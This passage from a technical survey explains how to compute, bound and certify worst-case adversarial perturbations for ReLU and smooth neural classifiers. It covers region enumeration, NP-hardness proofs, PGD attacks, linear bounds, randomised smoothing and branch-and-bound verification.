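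At ε = 0.6 the two ends of the ball are equally bad, each with a margin of 0.7. For any smaller ε the leftward step is the worst, so the problem would not have appeared. The failure depends on the size of the ball relative to the distance to the crease, and on how sharply the slope changes there.

### One linear program for each activation region

The one-input margin has two straight pieces, so finding its lowest value takes one calculation on each. The lowest margin is 0.5 on [−1, 0.4] and −0.3 on [0.4, 1], so the exact minimum is −0.3. The same method works for any ReLU network, with activation regions in place of intervals.

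Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, define an activation region as the set of inputs that switch on the same hidden units. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, each unit's incoming sum is an affine function of the input. The region is the set of inputs where this sum is positive for every unit that is on and zero or negative for the rest.

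Their example is a network with inputs x and y and two hidden layers of three units each. The units in the first hidden layer receive x, y and −y. Suppose the first two units of each layer are on and the third is off. In the first layer, this pattern requires x > 0 and y > 0. The units in the second layer then receive y − x, y and 0, so the pattern also requires y > x. Where 0 < x < y, the output is therefore (y − x) − y = −x. With a different pattern in the first layer, the second layer would receive different functions of x and y, so its inequalities would change too.

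The worst case in a ball is found by minimising the margin over the part of each region that lies inside the ball. The lowest of these minimums is the robust margin. Within a region the margin is affine, and the constraints are the inequalities that define the region and the ball. For an ℓ∞ or ℓ1 ball these are all linear, so each minimisation is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of variables. An ℓ2 ball adds one curved constraint, but the problem stays convex. With several classes, repeating the minimisation for each rival class gives exact robust accuracy.

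Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, give a procedure for visiting every region in a ball. It starts in the region that contains x, flips one unit at a time, and uses a linear program to check whether the new pattern has any points in the ball. If it does, the new region joins a queue, and the search continues until the queue is empty. They prove that the procedure misses no region. They also apply it to classifiers with several classes by maximising a sum of exponentials in each region, and state that the answer is guaranteed to be optimal because the sum is convex. Convexity gives that guarantee for minimising, but maximising the sum has the same difficulty as maximising the cross-entropy of a linear classifier, with the region's inequalities added.

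### Why the number of regions explodes

Many of the 2ˢ on-off patterns of a network with s hidden units impose contradictory conditions, so no input produces them. The six-unit network of Stargalla and colleagues has 7 regions out of a possible 64, and two of those 7 are so thin that they have no area.

For one hidden layer, the number of inputs sets a tighter limit. Each unit switches along a flat surface (a line when there are two inputs, a plane when there are three), and M such surfaces cut n-dimensional space into at most

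C(M, 0) + C(M, 1) + … + C(M, n)

pieces, where C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of M.

| Hidden units | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 10 inputs | At least as many inputs as units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 211 | 1,351 | 616,666 | 1,048,576 |
| 100 | 5,051 | 166,751 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 500,501 | 166,667,501 | 2.7 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |

The maximum number of regions grows only as a power of the number of units when a network has few inputs, but each added unit can double it when there are as many inputs as units. Trained networks may have far fewer regions than the maximum. Xu and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and 20 units, and it had 91 regions in the square they studied.

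The exact calculation is easiest along a single line through the input space. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) follow a network along a line and record each point where a unit switches. With l layers of d units, the number of pieces between these points grows no faster than dˡ, and their program often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. They also tested a network used to give aircraft advice on avoiding collisions. Along one line of approach, they found a stretch of strong left turns in the middle of a longer stretch of weak left turns, which testing at sample points had missed. The method finds the exact worst case for a network with one input, but for a photograph it finds only the worst case along the chosen line.

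A small ball also helps, because only the units that can switch inside it matter. A first-layer unit with weights w and constant b can switch exactly when |w·x + b| ≤ ε‖w‖\*, where ‖·‖\* is the dual norm. If no unit in the network can switch, the network is affine throughout the ball and the linear formula is exact. Kuelbs and colleagues use this to train ReLU networks with one hidden layer, adding constraints that keep every unit in the same state throughout the ball around each training example. In large problems they replace the constraints with penalties, so the formula holds only approximately. Without such constraints, the number of regions rises quickly with the number of units that can switch. If 30 units can switch, the ball may contain up to 2³⁰ regions, or about a billion.

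One can also check the corners of the regions instead of solving linear programs, since an affine function on a region with flat sides is lowest at a corner. Soltanalian did this for networks with one hidden layer of 32 units and three inputs limited to a box. Each corner lies where three planes meet, chosen from the 32 planes where units switch and the six faces of the box, so there are 8,436 combinations. Checking them all gave the same optimum as a separate exact solver on 44 networks, up to rounding error. With ten inputs and the same 32 units, there would be about 16 billion combinations.

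Even predicting how long an enumeration will take is difficult. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting a network's regions exactly is #P-hard with just one hidden layer, so a fast method would also solve a large class of counting problems that researchers believe are intractable. This does not prove that finding the worst-case input is hard, because a method might find it without visiting every region. Branch-and-bound verifiers, for example, rule out whole groups of regions at once.

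### Smooth activations

Some networks use smooth functions such as tanh in place of the ReLU. These have no flat pieces to enumerate, but calculus gives conditions that any worst-case input must meet. Haldar and Song describe an attacker who follows the gradient of the loss and, on reaching the surface of the ball, slides along it for as long as the loss keeps rising. This movement can stop in two kinds of place: inside the ball where the gradient is zero, or on the surface where the gradient is perpendicular to it. For an ℓ2 ball, the conditions are

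∇L(x + δ) = λδ, with λ ≥ 0, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, and λ = 0 unless ‖δ‖₂ = ε

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For an ℓ∞ ball, each input number has its own condition. Either it has moved by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, or the slope in that direction is zero.

For a linear score, the gradient of the margin is constant, so the direction of δ is known at once and ε fixes its length. Now suppose the score is a sum of terms aⱼ·tanh(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) and the label is +1. If the lowest margin lies on the surface of an ℓ2 ball, then

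Σⱼ aⱼ(1 − tanh²(wⱼ·(x + δ) + bⱼ))wⱼ = −λδ

The unknown δ appears inside every tanh and again on the right-hand side. No algebraic steps isolate it in general, and each additional layer nests one tanh inside another. Finding one solution would not be enough, because lesser peaks of the loss and saddle points (flat spots that are a peak in some directions and a valley in others) satisfy the same conditions. One would have to find every solution and compare the losses.

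Polynomial activations are the exception because they allow an exact calculation, at least for very small networks. Alexandr and colleagues study networks whose units output a power of z, such as z², and look for the smallest ℓ2 change that flips the label. The conditions for this change form a system of polynomial equations, which typically has a finite number of solutions. They solve it by homotopy continuation, which gradually deforms a simpler system with known solutions into this one and tracks each solution along the way. The distance from the input x to the closest real solution is the size of the smallest change.

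The exact calculation requires solving a system of polynomial equations, and the number of solutions measures how much work that takes. A network with one hidden layer of squaring units has 2m solutions, where m is the number of inputs or hidden units, whichever is smaller. Solving the system generally amounts to finding the roots of a polynomial of degree 2m, so there is no general formula in radicals when m is 3 or more. A network with four inputs and one hidden layer of four cubing units has 45 solutions. One with three inputs and hidden layers of three, three and two squaring units has 328.

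For two hidden layers of squaring units, each at least as wide as the input, the number of solutions is 2(3ⁿ − 1), where n is the number of inputs. That is 52 for three inputs, 118,096 for ten, and about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Most of the solutions are usually complex numbers that don't correspond to any actual input, but homotopy continuation has to track them all to be sure of finding the real ones.

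## How hard is it to find the worst-case input of a ReLU network?

Enumerating activation regions takes too long on large networks. Complexity theory shows that no other method is fast on every ReLU network unless thousands of other problems also have fast algorithms, which researchers have sought for decades without success.

### NP-hard and co-NP-complete

Complexity theory deals with yes-or-no questions, such as "does this ball contain an input that the network gets wrong?" A question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Here the proof is an adversarial example, which anyone can check by running the network on it and looking at the label. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without being given a proof.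 A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP.

The opposite question is "does the network get every input in the ball right?" It belongs to co-NP, the class in which every "no" has a short proof. Here that proof is an input in the ball that the network gets wrong, which a successful attacker can always provide. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves that certifying the robustness of ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, meaning that it is in co-NP and at least as hard as every other problem in that class. If NP and co-NP differ, as most researchers expect, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness for a defender to provide.

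### A network that computes the largest cut

A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined by edges. A cut sorts the nodes into two groups, and its size is the number of edges that run between the groups. Finding the largest cut is a classic NP-hard problem. Soltanalian describes a ReLU network that has one input number xᵢ for each node and outputs

g(x) = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

where the sum runs over the edges. Since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), one hidden layer with two units per edge is enough. Let each input range from 0 to 1. The resulting region, the unit cube, is an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5.

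At a corner of the cube, every input is 0 or 1, which sorts the nodes into two groups. An edge adds 1 to the output if its ends are in different groups and 0 if they are in the same group, so g is the size of the cut. No other point of the cube gives a higher output than the best corner. With all inputs but one fixed, g is convex in the remaining input, so it is highest at 0 or 1. From any point, we can therefore move the inputs to 0 or 1 one at a time and reach a corner without lowering g. The highest output is thus the size of the largest cut.

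For a triangle, g is twice the gap between the largest and smallest inputs. Its maximum is 2, reached at (1, 0, 0). The triangle's largest cut also contains two edges, because two of the three nodes must share a group, so the edge between them stays uncut.

To turn g into a classifier, let the margin be c − g(x). If c = 1.5, the triangle's margin is 1.5 at the centre of the cube and −0.5 at (1, 0, 0), so an attacker can cause an error. If c = 2.5, the lowest margin is 0.5 and the classifier is right everywhere in the cube. For any graph, setting c = k − 0.5 makes the classifier vulnerable exactly when the graph has a cut of size k or more. If we had a fast way to decide whether the ball contains an adversarial example, we could therefore find the size of the largest cut quickly by trying each k in turn.

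Gradient attacks such as FGSM and PGD do not move if they start at the centre of the cube. Every hidden unit receives exactly zero there, and software usually takes the slope of the ReLU at zero to be zero. The computed gradient is therefore zero, even though moving the triangle's inputs apart in any way raises g. For the triangle, a random starting point is enough to avoid this problem. If x₁ is the largest input and x₃ the smallest, the gradient of g is (2, 0, −2), and following it leads to an output of 2.

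On larger graphs, an attack can also stop at a local maximum. One example is the graph formed by the eight corners and twelve edges of a box. Putting every corner in the opposite group from its neighbours cuts all 12 edges. Another grouping puts the two ends of each upright edge in the same group and alternates the groups around the box. This cuts only the eight horizontal edges, but moving any one node to the other group would add one edge to the cut and remove two. Small changes to the inputs also lower g, so PGD that comes close to the corresponding corner of the unit cube settles there, at an output of 8. Random restarts soon find 12 on a graph this small, but no known polynomial-time method finds the largest cut of every graph.

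The problem is as hard for a tiny ε as for ε = 0.5, because the highest value of g within distance ε of the centre is 2ε times the largest cut. The linear formula is not exact for any ε > 0, because every hidden unit switches on or off at the centre.

### Cross-entropy with linear scores

Cuts also explain why a linear classifier with many classes is unlikely to have a formula for the corner of an ℓ∞ ball where the cross-entropy is highest. Give the true class a constant score of 0, and give each edge two wrong classes with scores t(xᵢ − xⱼ) and t(xⱼ − xᵢ), where t is any positive number. The cross-entropy is then

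log(1 + Σ [exp(t(xᵢ − xⱼ)) + exp(t(xⱼ − xᵢ))])

The sum is convex in each input, so the loss is again highest at a corner of the unit cube. At a corner, each uncut edge adds 2 to the sum and each cut edge adds eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ, which is more than 2. If the graph has M edges and the corner cuts C of them, the loss is

log(1 + 2M + C(eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ − 2))

The loss rises with C, so the worst-case input gives the largest cut. For the triangle with t = 1, the loss is 1.946 when no edge is cut and 2.216 when two are.

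Finding the highest loss is hard here, but the dual-norm formula still shows whether an attacker can change the label. The hardness also depends on the number of classes growing with the graph. With ten classes, the number of corners that could be the worst case grows only as the eighth power of the number of inputs, which is polynomial.

### Encoding logic problems

The hardness of the problem for ReLU networks has been known since 2017, when Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved it with a different construction. They started from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so as to satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Their network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes "not c" as 1 − c. If the three terms of a clause have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

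1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The sum over all clauses equals the number of clauses exactly when the choice satisfies every one.

This works for inputs of exactly 0 or 1, but an attacker may also choose values in between. If every input is 0.5, each clause has the value 1 − ReLU(−0.5) = 1, and the sum reaches its maximum even when the problem has no solution. Katz and colleagues try to exclude such inputs by requiring that ReLU(s − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + s) be at most s, for a small number s. But this expression never exceeds s between 0 and 1, so the condition excludes nothing. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) replaces it with x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which holds between 0 and 1 only at the two ends. The proof works with this condition, and the cut construction proves hardness without it.

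Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) showed in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that the inner maximisation, finding the highest loss, is NP-hard for ReLU networks when each input number may vary within an interval. This follows easily from Katz and colleagues' theorem, because anyone who can compute the highest loss can tell whether it exceeds a given value.

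Sinha and colleagues also found a version of the problem that is easy for smooth networks, where the slope of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. It replaces the limit on δ with a penalty of (γ/2)‖δ‖₂², subtracted from the loss. If γ is greater than L, the penalized loss curves downwards everywhere, so it has a single peak and gradient steps find it. The δ at the peak is also an exact worst case for the ℓ2 ball whose radius is its own length, because any δ in that ball with a higher loss would have no larger penalty, and so would be higher than the peak.

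The limitation is that this radius cannot be chosen. It equals the slope of the loss at the peak divided by γ, so it is tiny for a network with high curvature. When Sinha and colleagues allowed larger perturbations of MNIST digits, the guarantee of a single peak failed for more than 10% of the examples.

Smoothness alone does not make the original problem easy. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that verification is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid and other common smooth activations, even with only six units per layer. The result holds even if the verifier only has to be right when the answer is clear by a set tolerance.

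### Approximate answers

An approximate answer is sometimes much easier to find than an exact one. For example, assigning each node of a graph to one of two groups at random separates the endpoints of half the edges on average, so it is easy to find a split that cuts at least half as many edges as the best split. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, asked whether the smallest ℓ1 change that flips a network's label is also easy to approximate.

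They used the set-cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets from a list that together contain every element. For example, the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4} cover the numbers 1 to 4 with two sets, the first and the last. The network has one input per set, and all inputs start at 0, so no set is chosen. Its output becomes positive only when the chosen sets cover every element. Choosing a set means raising its input by about 1, so the smallest ℓ1 change that flips the label about equals the smallest number of sets that cover every element. With d sets on the list, an input counts as chosen once it exceeds 1 − 1/d, so the smallest change is at least 1 − 1/d times that number and at most the number itself.

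Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to approximate set cover within a factor much smaller than the natural logarithm of the number of elements. Weng and colleagues conclude that the same limit holds for the smallest ℓ1 change, with the number of hidden units, n, in place of the number of elements. For 10,000 units, ln n is about 9. Their proof counts only the units that represent elements, and counting all of them would put a smaller constant in front of ln n. With either count, the best approximation factor that a polynomial-time method can guarantee grows without limit as networks get larger.

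Approximating a network's highest output within any factor, however large, is NP-hard. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier proof of this result. The paper's networks have a positive maximum if the underlying problem has a solution, and a maximum of zero or less if it does not. Even an estimate that is off by a factor of a million would have the right sign, which is enough to tell whether the problem has a solution.

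Subtracting a constant gives the cut network the same property. It is easy to find a value of g within a factor of two of the maximum, but the sign of the maximum of g − (k − 0.5) shows whether a cut of size k exists. Robustness also depends on the sign of the lowest margin, so a good approximation to g is not enough to determine it.

### Few inputs, few layers or narrow layers

Restricting one aspect of the network's size helps less than one might expect. For a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n units, enumerating the regions takes roughly nʰᵈ steps. A much better algorithm might take something like 2ᵈn² steps, where the number of inputs affects only the multiplier of n². With 10 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 units, that would reduce 10³⁰ steps to about 10⁹.

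Froese and colleagues prove that no such algorithm exists if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This widely used assumption states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. The power of n must then grow in proportion to the number of inputs, so simple enumeration is close to the best possible general method. Each added hidden layer also makes the problem hard for a higher class in the W-hierarchy, a series of classes used to rank problems that resist algorithms of the faster kind.

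The proof for one hidden layer encodes a hard graph problem in a network with very few inputs. Each node of the graph has one of k colours, and the problem is to decide whether it is possible to pick one node of each colour so that every two picked nodes share an edge. The network has one input for each colour and identifies each node by a number. A first group of hidden units adds a spike of height 1 to the output whenever an input equals the number of a node of its colour. A second group adds a spike whenever the sum of two inputs equals the sum of the numbers of two nodes that share an edge.

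The numbers must all have different pairwise sums, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, so that each sum identifies a single pair. For three colours, the highest output is 3 + 3 = 6 if a suitable choice of nodes exists and at most 5 otherwise.

The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if their depth is unlimited. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes a whole 3-SAT assignment in one number. In base 4, the number has one digit for each variable, 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, the assignment true, false, true becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 0.453125. The network outputs 0 exactly when the encoded assignment satisfies every clause.

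The ball around an image also includes inputs with other digits, which do not encode an assignment. Bournez and colleagues use part of the network to flag these invalid digits, and they prove that verification over a full box of inputs is NP-complete with only four units per layer.

Packing many variables into one number requires exact arithmetic. An ordinary 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, enough for about 12 variables. The hardness of very narrow networks may therefore matter little for networks run on real computers. The cut network does not need this precision because its weights are 1 and −1 and its highest output occurs where every input is 0 or 1.

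### Random noise and uncertain weights

The networks in these proofs have carefully chosen weights, so one might hope that changing them slightly would make the problem easy. The simplex method for linear programming is similar in this way, since it is slow on some specially built problems but fast on average once random noise is added to them.

Soltanalian proves that exact verification remains hard even when small random noise is added to a network's weights. The result covers starting networks whose weights lie between −1 and 1, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) added to each weight. No exact verifier runs in polynomial time on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which researchers doubt.

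The proof starts from 3-SAT problems in which either some assignment satisfies all m clauses or every assignment leaves at least a tenth of them unsatisfied. Telling these two types apart is NP-hard. Soltanalian builds a network with four hidden units per clause whose highest output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses an assignment can leave unsatisfied. The highest output is therefore m/3 for the first type and at most 0.3m for the second.

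A threshold halfway between these values is about 0.017m from each. The noise shifts the network's output by at most about 0.009m on average, so it rarely moves the highest output across the threshold. The probability that it does is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% for 64 clauses. The argument also holds for larger problems, because the gap grows with m as fast as the effect of the noise does.

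*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) studies a different kind of uncertainty, in which an adversary chooses the weights within given limits. This models faults in computer memory or inaccuracies in analogue hardware. When only the inputs are uncertain, each unit multiplies unknowns by fixed weights, so the conditions are linear once the on-off pattern is fixed. When the weights are uncertain, a unit may multiply two unknowns together. For example, if a linear network computes u·v·x and x is fixed at 1, the output is 1 only when uv = 1, which is not a linear condition on u and v.

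Wurm proves that verification with uncertain weights is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and researchers believe it is harder. The result holds even when each weight can vary only within a narrow interval and no unit applies a nonlinear function. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that such linear networks are easy to verify when the weights are fixed and only the inputs are uncertain, because the problem reduces to a linear program.

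More complicated questions about inputs can also be harder than robustness. One example is whether a network has a backdoor, a single trigger pattern that makes it fail on every input of a given kind. Wurm shows that, if the trigger's values come from a finite list, this question is complete for a complexity class one level above NP and co-NP. A polynomial number of robustness checks could not answer it unless several classes that researchers believe are different are in fact equal.

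### What hardness rules out

If a formula gave the worst-case input of every ReLU network and a computer could evaluate it in polynomial time, applying it to a graph's cut network would give that graph's largest cut in polynomial time, which would mean that P equals NP.

The theorems concern the hardest networks of each kind. Their proofs construct networks from graphs and logic problems and set the weights by hand, whereas an image classifier gets its weights from training on photographs. Soltanalian states that the noise theorem does not show typical trained networks to be hard. Adding noise to a specially built network does not turn it into a trained one, and the theorems do not show how often training produces a hard network.

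Particular cases may still be solvable, because NP-hardness describes how the time grows with the size of the problem and sets no minimum for any one network. A computer can check all 524,288 ways to split a 20-node graph into two groups in well under a second. Weng and colleagues reported in 2018 that the Reluplex verifier could take a few hours to check one input of a network with 300 hidden units, but it gave an exact answer. Their much faster method computed lower bounds on the smallest change that flips the classification. On small trained networks, these bounds were within a factor of two or three of the exact value, despite their theorem about the worst case.

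Unless P = NP, any polynomial-time attack for all ReLU networks will miss some adversarial examples, and any polynomial-time certification method that never wrongly calls a ReLU network robust will fail to certify some robust ones.

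## What do researchers compute in place of the exact worst case?

When a network is too large for an exact calculation, researchers compute upper and lower bounds on the robust margin, which is the lowest margin in the ball of allowed perturbations. An attack gives an upper bound by finding one perturbation in the ball, since the lowest margin cannot be higher than the margin there. A certified bound is a value that the margin provably never falls below. An attacker can fool the classifier if the upper bound is negative, and no perturbation in the ball can fool it if the certified bound is positive. Often the upper bound is positive and the certified bound is negative, so the two don't settle whether the classifier is robust. A complete verifier then tightens the bounds until it has an answer or runs out of time. All of these methods use the linear formula.

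### Attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the linear formula to a deep network, replacing the weights with g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The resulting perturbation is δ = ε·sign(g). It may not be the exact worst case, because g changes as the input moves, so the linear approximation can be inaccurate.

PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient g after each one. As *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* explains, each step maximizes the linear function g·v over moves v of norm at most α. Under ℓ∞, the best move changes every input number by α. Under ℓ2, it has length α and follows the gradient, and under ℓ1, it changes only the number with the steepest slope, by α. If the step ends outside the ball, PGD moves to the nearest point inside. For ℓ∞, this clips each number's total change to between −ε and ε.

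Mądry and colleagues start PGD at a random point in the ball. The starting point matters for the earlier one-input network, whose margin is 1 + 0.5δ − 3·ReLU(δ − 0.4). With ε = 1, a run that starts above δ = 0.4 ends at δ = 1, where the margin is −0.3. A run that starts below 0.4 ends at δ = −1, where the margin is 0.5. A uniformly random start is above 0.4 with probability 0.6/2 = 0.3, so ten independent starts all miss the error with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%.

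More computation can only improve the estimate. For their adversarially trained MNIST network, with ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues measured 95.6% accuracy under FGSM, 93.2% under one run of 40-step PGD, and 89.3% under 100-step PGD with 20 restarts. All three are upper limits on the same robust accuracy, so the lowest is the best estimate. Many researchers now use AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that combines versions of PGD with a search for the nearest point of the decision boundary and a random search that needs no gradients. Johnson and Rim (2026) found in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* that AutoAttack reliably beat their own PGD attack on MNIST, even when they gave PGD thousands of steps.

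An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Suppose we multiply the weights of the linear classifier w = (2, −1, 0.5) by 1,000. Its flipping distances stay the same, but the margin at x = (1, 1, 0) is now 1,000. The gradient of the logistic loss then contains the factor 1/(1 + exp(1000)), which a computer rounds to zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged. Dividing the score by 1,000 before the attack prevents this.

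Raina, Tan and colleagues found a similar effect in text classifiers (*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, 2024). They rescaled the scores of a film-review classifier so that its confidence was almost always close to 100%, without changing any of its labels. Its accuracy under a word-swapping attack rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. Such attacks search for edits that lower the classifier's confidence, and after the rescaling most edits had almost no visible effect on it. Most of the gain disappeared when the attacker first scaled the confidence back to a normal range.

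### What random restarts can show

Since the loss of a deep network can have many separate peaks, Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, so the runs had not all found the same peak. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that although isolated higher peaks might exist, no attack based only on gradients would find a much higher loss than PGD does.

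If a fraction p of the starting points lead to such a peak, all 100,000 runs miss it with probability (1 − p)^100,000. This is below 5% if p is more than about 1 in 33,000, so peaks with a larger p are unlikely for those images. But a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, and p could easily be smaller. For example, if PGD finds the peak only when 20 particular numbers all start in the correct half of their range, p is about one in a million, and 100,000 runs would miss the peak 91% of the time.

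People have deliberately built networks with such hidden peaks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of test problems that all contain adversarial examples, some placed where PGD has trouble finding them. The designers use these problems to catch faulty verifiers, since any claim that one of the networks is robust must be wrong.

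Inputs with similar losses can still get different labels, because a slightly higher loss is enough to cause an error when the margin is close to zero. On the MNIST network, raising the number of restarts from 1 to 20 lowered the accuracy under 40-step PGD from 93.2% to 90.4%.

### Certified bounds

The simplest certified bound, the interval bound, comes from computing a range for every value in the network. In the one-input example, 1 + 0.5δ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The hidden unit's input lies between −1.4 and 0.6, so its output lies between 0 and 0.6. The margin is therefore at least 0.5 − 3·0.6 = −1.3, while the true minimum is −0.3. The bound is loose because it combines the lowest value of 1 + 0.5δ, at δ = −1, with the highest output of the hidden unit, at δ = 1, and no single perturbation gives both.

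Weng and colleagues get a better bound by keeping track of how each unit depends on the input. A unit that stays on throughout the ball is already linear, and one that stays off outputs zero. If a unit can switch, its incoming sum z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, and its output lies between two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

In the example, l = −1.4 and u = 0.6, so the slope is 0.3 and the hidden unit's output is at most 0.3(δ + 1). The margin subtracts three times this output, so

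margin ≥ 1 + 0.5δ − 0.9(δ + 1) = 0.1 − 0.4δ

The right-hand side is linear in δ, and the dual-norm formula gives its lowest value, 0.1 − 0.4ε. With ε = 1 this is −0.3, the true minimum. The bound is exact because only one ReLU and one input are involved. The upper line touches the ReLU at both ends of the range, which here are also the two ends of the ball.

For a deep network, the calculation finds l and u for each unit layer by layer, using the bounds on earlier layers. Every unit that can switch is then replaced by one of its two lines, which leaves a linear function of the input. If this function has weights a, its lowest value in the ball is its value at x minus ε‖a‖\*, which is a closed form for the bound but not for the worst case.

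The bound loosens when more units can switch, because no single input may put all of them where their lines are accurate. The network that computes the largest cut of a triangle is an example. It adds up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over the three edges, with two ReLU units per edge, and its highest output on the unit cube is 2. For each edge the upper lines give

|z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) ≤ 0.5(z + 1) + 0.5(1 − z) = 1

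so the bound on the total is 3. Interval bounds give 6, because they let both units of an edge reach 1 at the same time. With a margin of 2.5 minus the output, the true lowest value is 0.5, but the linear bound is −0.5 and cannot certify the classifier. For any graph this bound equals the number of edges, so it gives no information about how many of them a cut can actually separate. In deeper networks the errors also build up, since loose bounds on one layer widen the ranges l to u in the next.

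Weng and colleagues measured both sides of the bracket on MNIST networks. They looked for the smallest ℓ∞ change that turns the label into a randomly chosen wrong one, and averaged the results over 100 images:

| Network | Certified lower limit | Exact value | Smallest change found by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 units | 0.031 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| 3 layers of 20 units | 0.023 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
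| 2 layers of 1,024 units | 0.031 | not computed | 0.129 |
| 3 layers of 1,024 units | 0.022 | not computed | 0.148 |

On the small networks, the attack came much closer to the exact value than the certified limit did. On the larger ones, the exact verifier was too slow, and the two limits differed by a factor of four to seven. Nobody can tell from these numbers alone how much of that gap comes from loose bounds. The certified limit has the advantage of speed. The method handled networks with more than 10,000 units in tens of seconds on one processor core.

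### Randomised smoothing

Another way to get a certificate is to change the classifier. Randomised smoothing adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the original network, called the base classifier, on each noisy copy, and outputs the most common label. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved an exact guarantee for this procedure. With two labels, if the noise has standard deviation σ and the base classifier is right on a noisy copy with probability p, where p is above one half, then no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than

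σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed label. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The proof uses no information about the network except p. It finds the base classifier that would lose the most accuracy if the input moved by δ, among all those that are right with probability p around x. Moving the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies in the direction of δ, and the copies furthest along that direction become more common by the largest factor. The worst base classifier therefore makes all its errors there, beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. It is right on a half-space, so it is linear. After a move of length r, it is right with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which falls to one half when r reaches σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

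If the base classifier is linear, the certificate equals the classifier's true flipping distance. For w = (2, −1, 0.5) and x = (1, 1, 0), the ℓ2 distance is 0.436. With σ = 0.5, p is Φ(0.436/0.5), or about 0.81, and the formula also gives 0.436.

For a nonlinear network, the certified radius depends on the noise level σ. In the one-input example, the classifier is right when δ is between −2 and 0.88. With σ = 0.5, p is about 0.961 and the certified radius is about 0.88. With σ = 2, many noisy copies fall outside that range on one side or the other, so p drops to about 0.511 and the radius shrinks to about 0.06.

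For a deep network, researchers estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence. If the base classifier gets all of 100,000 noisy copies right, they can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Covering a large ℓ∞ ball therefore takes a lot of noise. For a CIFAR-10 photograph and ε = 8/255, the corners of the ball are at an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 from the centre. To reach them with that many samples, σ must be at least 0.46 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to hide much of the picture. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so an attacker may still fool the base classifier within the same radius.

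### Complete verifiers

A complete verifier always reaches the right answer if it has enough time, apart from rounding errors. Most of the best ones use branch and bound. The verifier first computes a certified bound for the whole ball. If the bound is not positive, it picks a unit that can switch and splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. The unit is linear in each case, so the new bounds are often tighter. The verifier drops any case with a positive bound, looks for adversarial examples in the rest, and keeps splitting until it finds one or no cases remain.

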